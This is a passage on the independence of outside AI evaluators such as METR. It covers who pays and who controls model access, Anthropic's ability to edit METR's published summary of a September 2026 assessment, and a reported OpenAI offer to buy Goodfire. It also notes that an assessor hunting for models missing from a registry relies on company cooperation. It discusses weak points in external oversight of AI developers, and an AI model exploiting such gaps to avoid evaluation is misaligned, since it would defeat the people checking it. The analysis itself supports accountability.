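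METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI may try again to buy its assessor.

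An unpaid assessor still depends on the company, which controls access. METR was not paid for its September 2026 assessment of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, subject to METR's approval of the final text. An assessor looking for models missing from a registry would depend on the company even more. It would have to keep asking about clusters and storage folders that the company had already explained, and under a voluntary agreement the company could decide not to invite it back.
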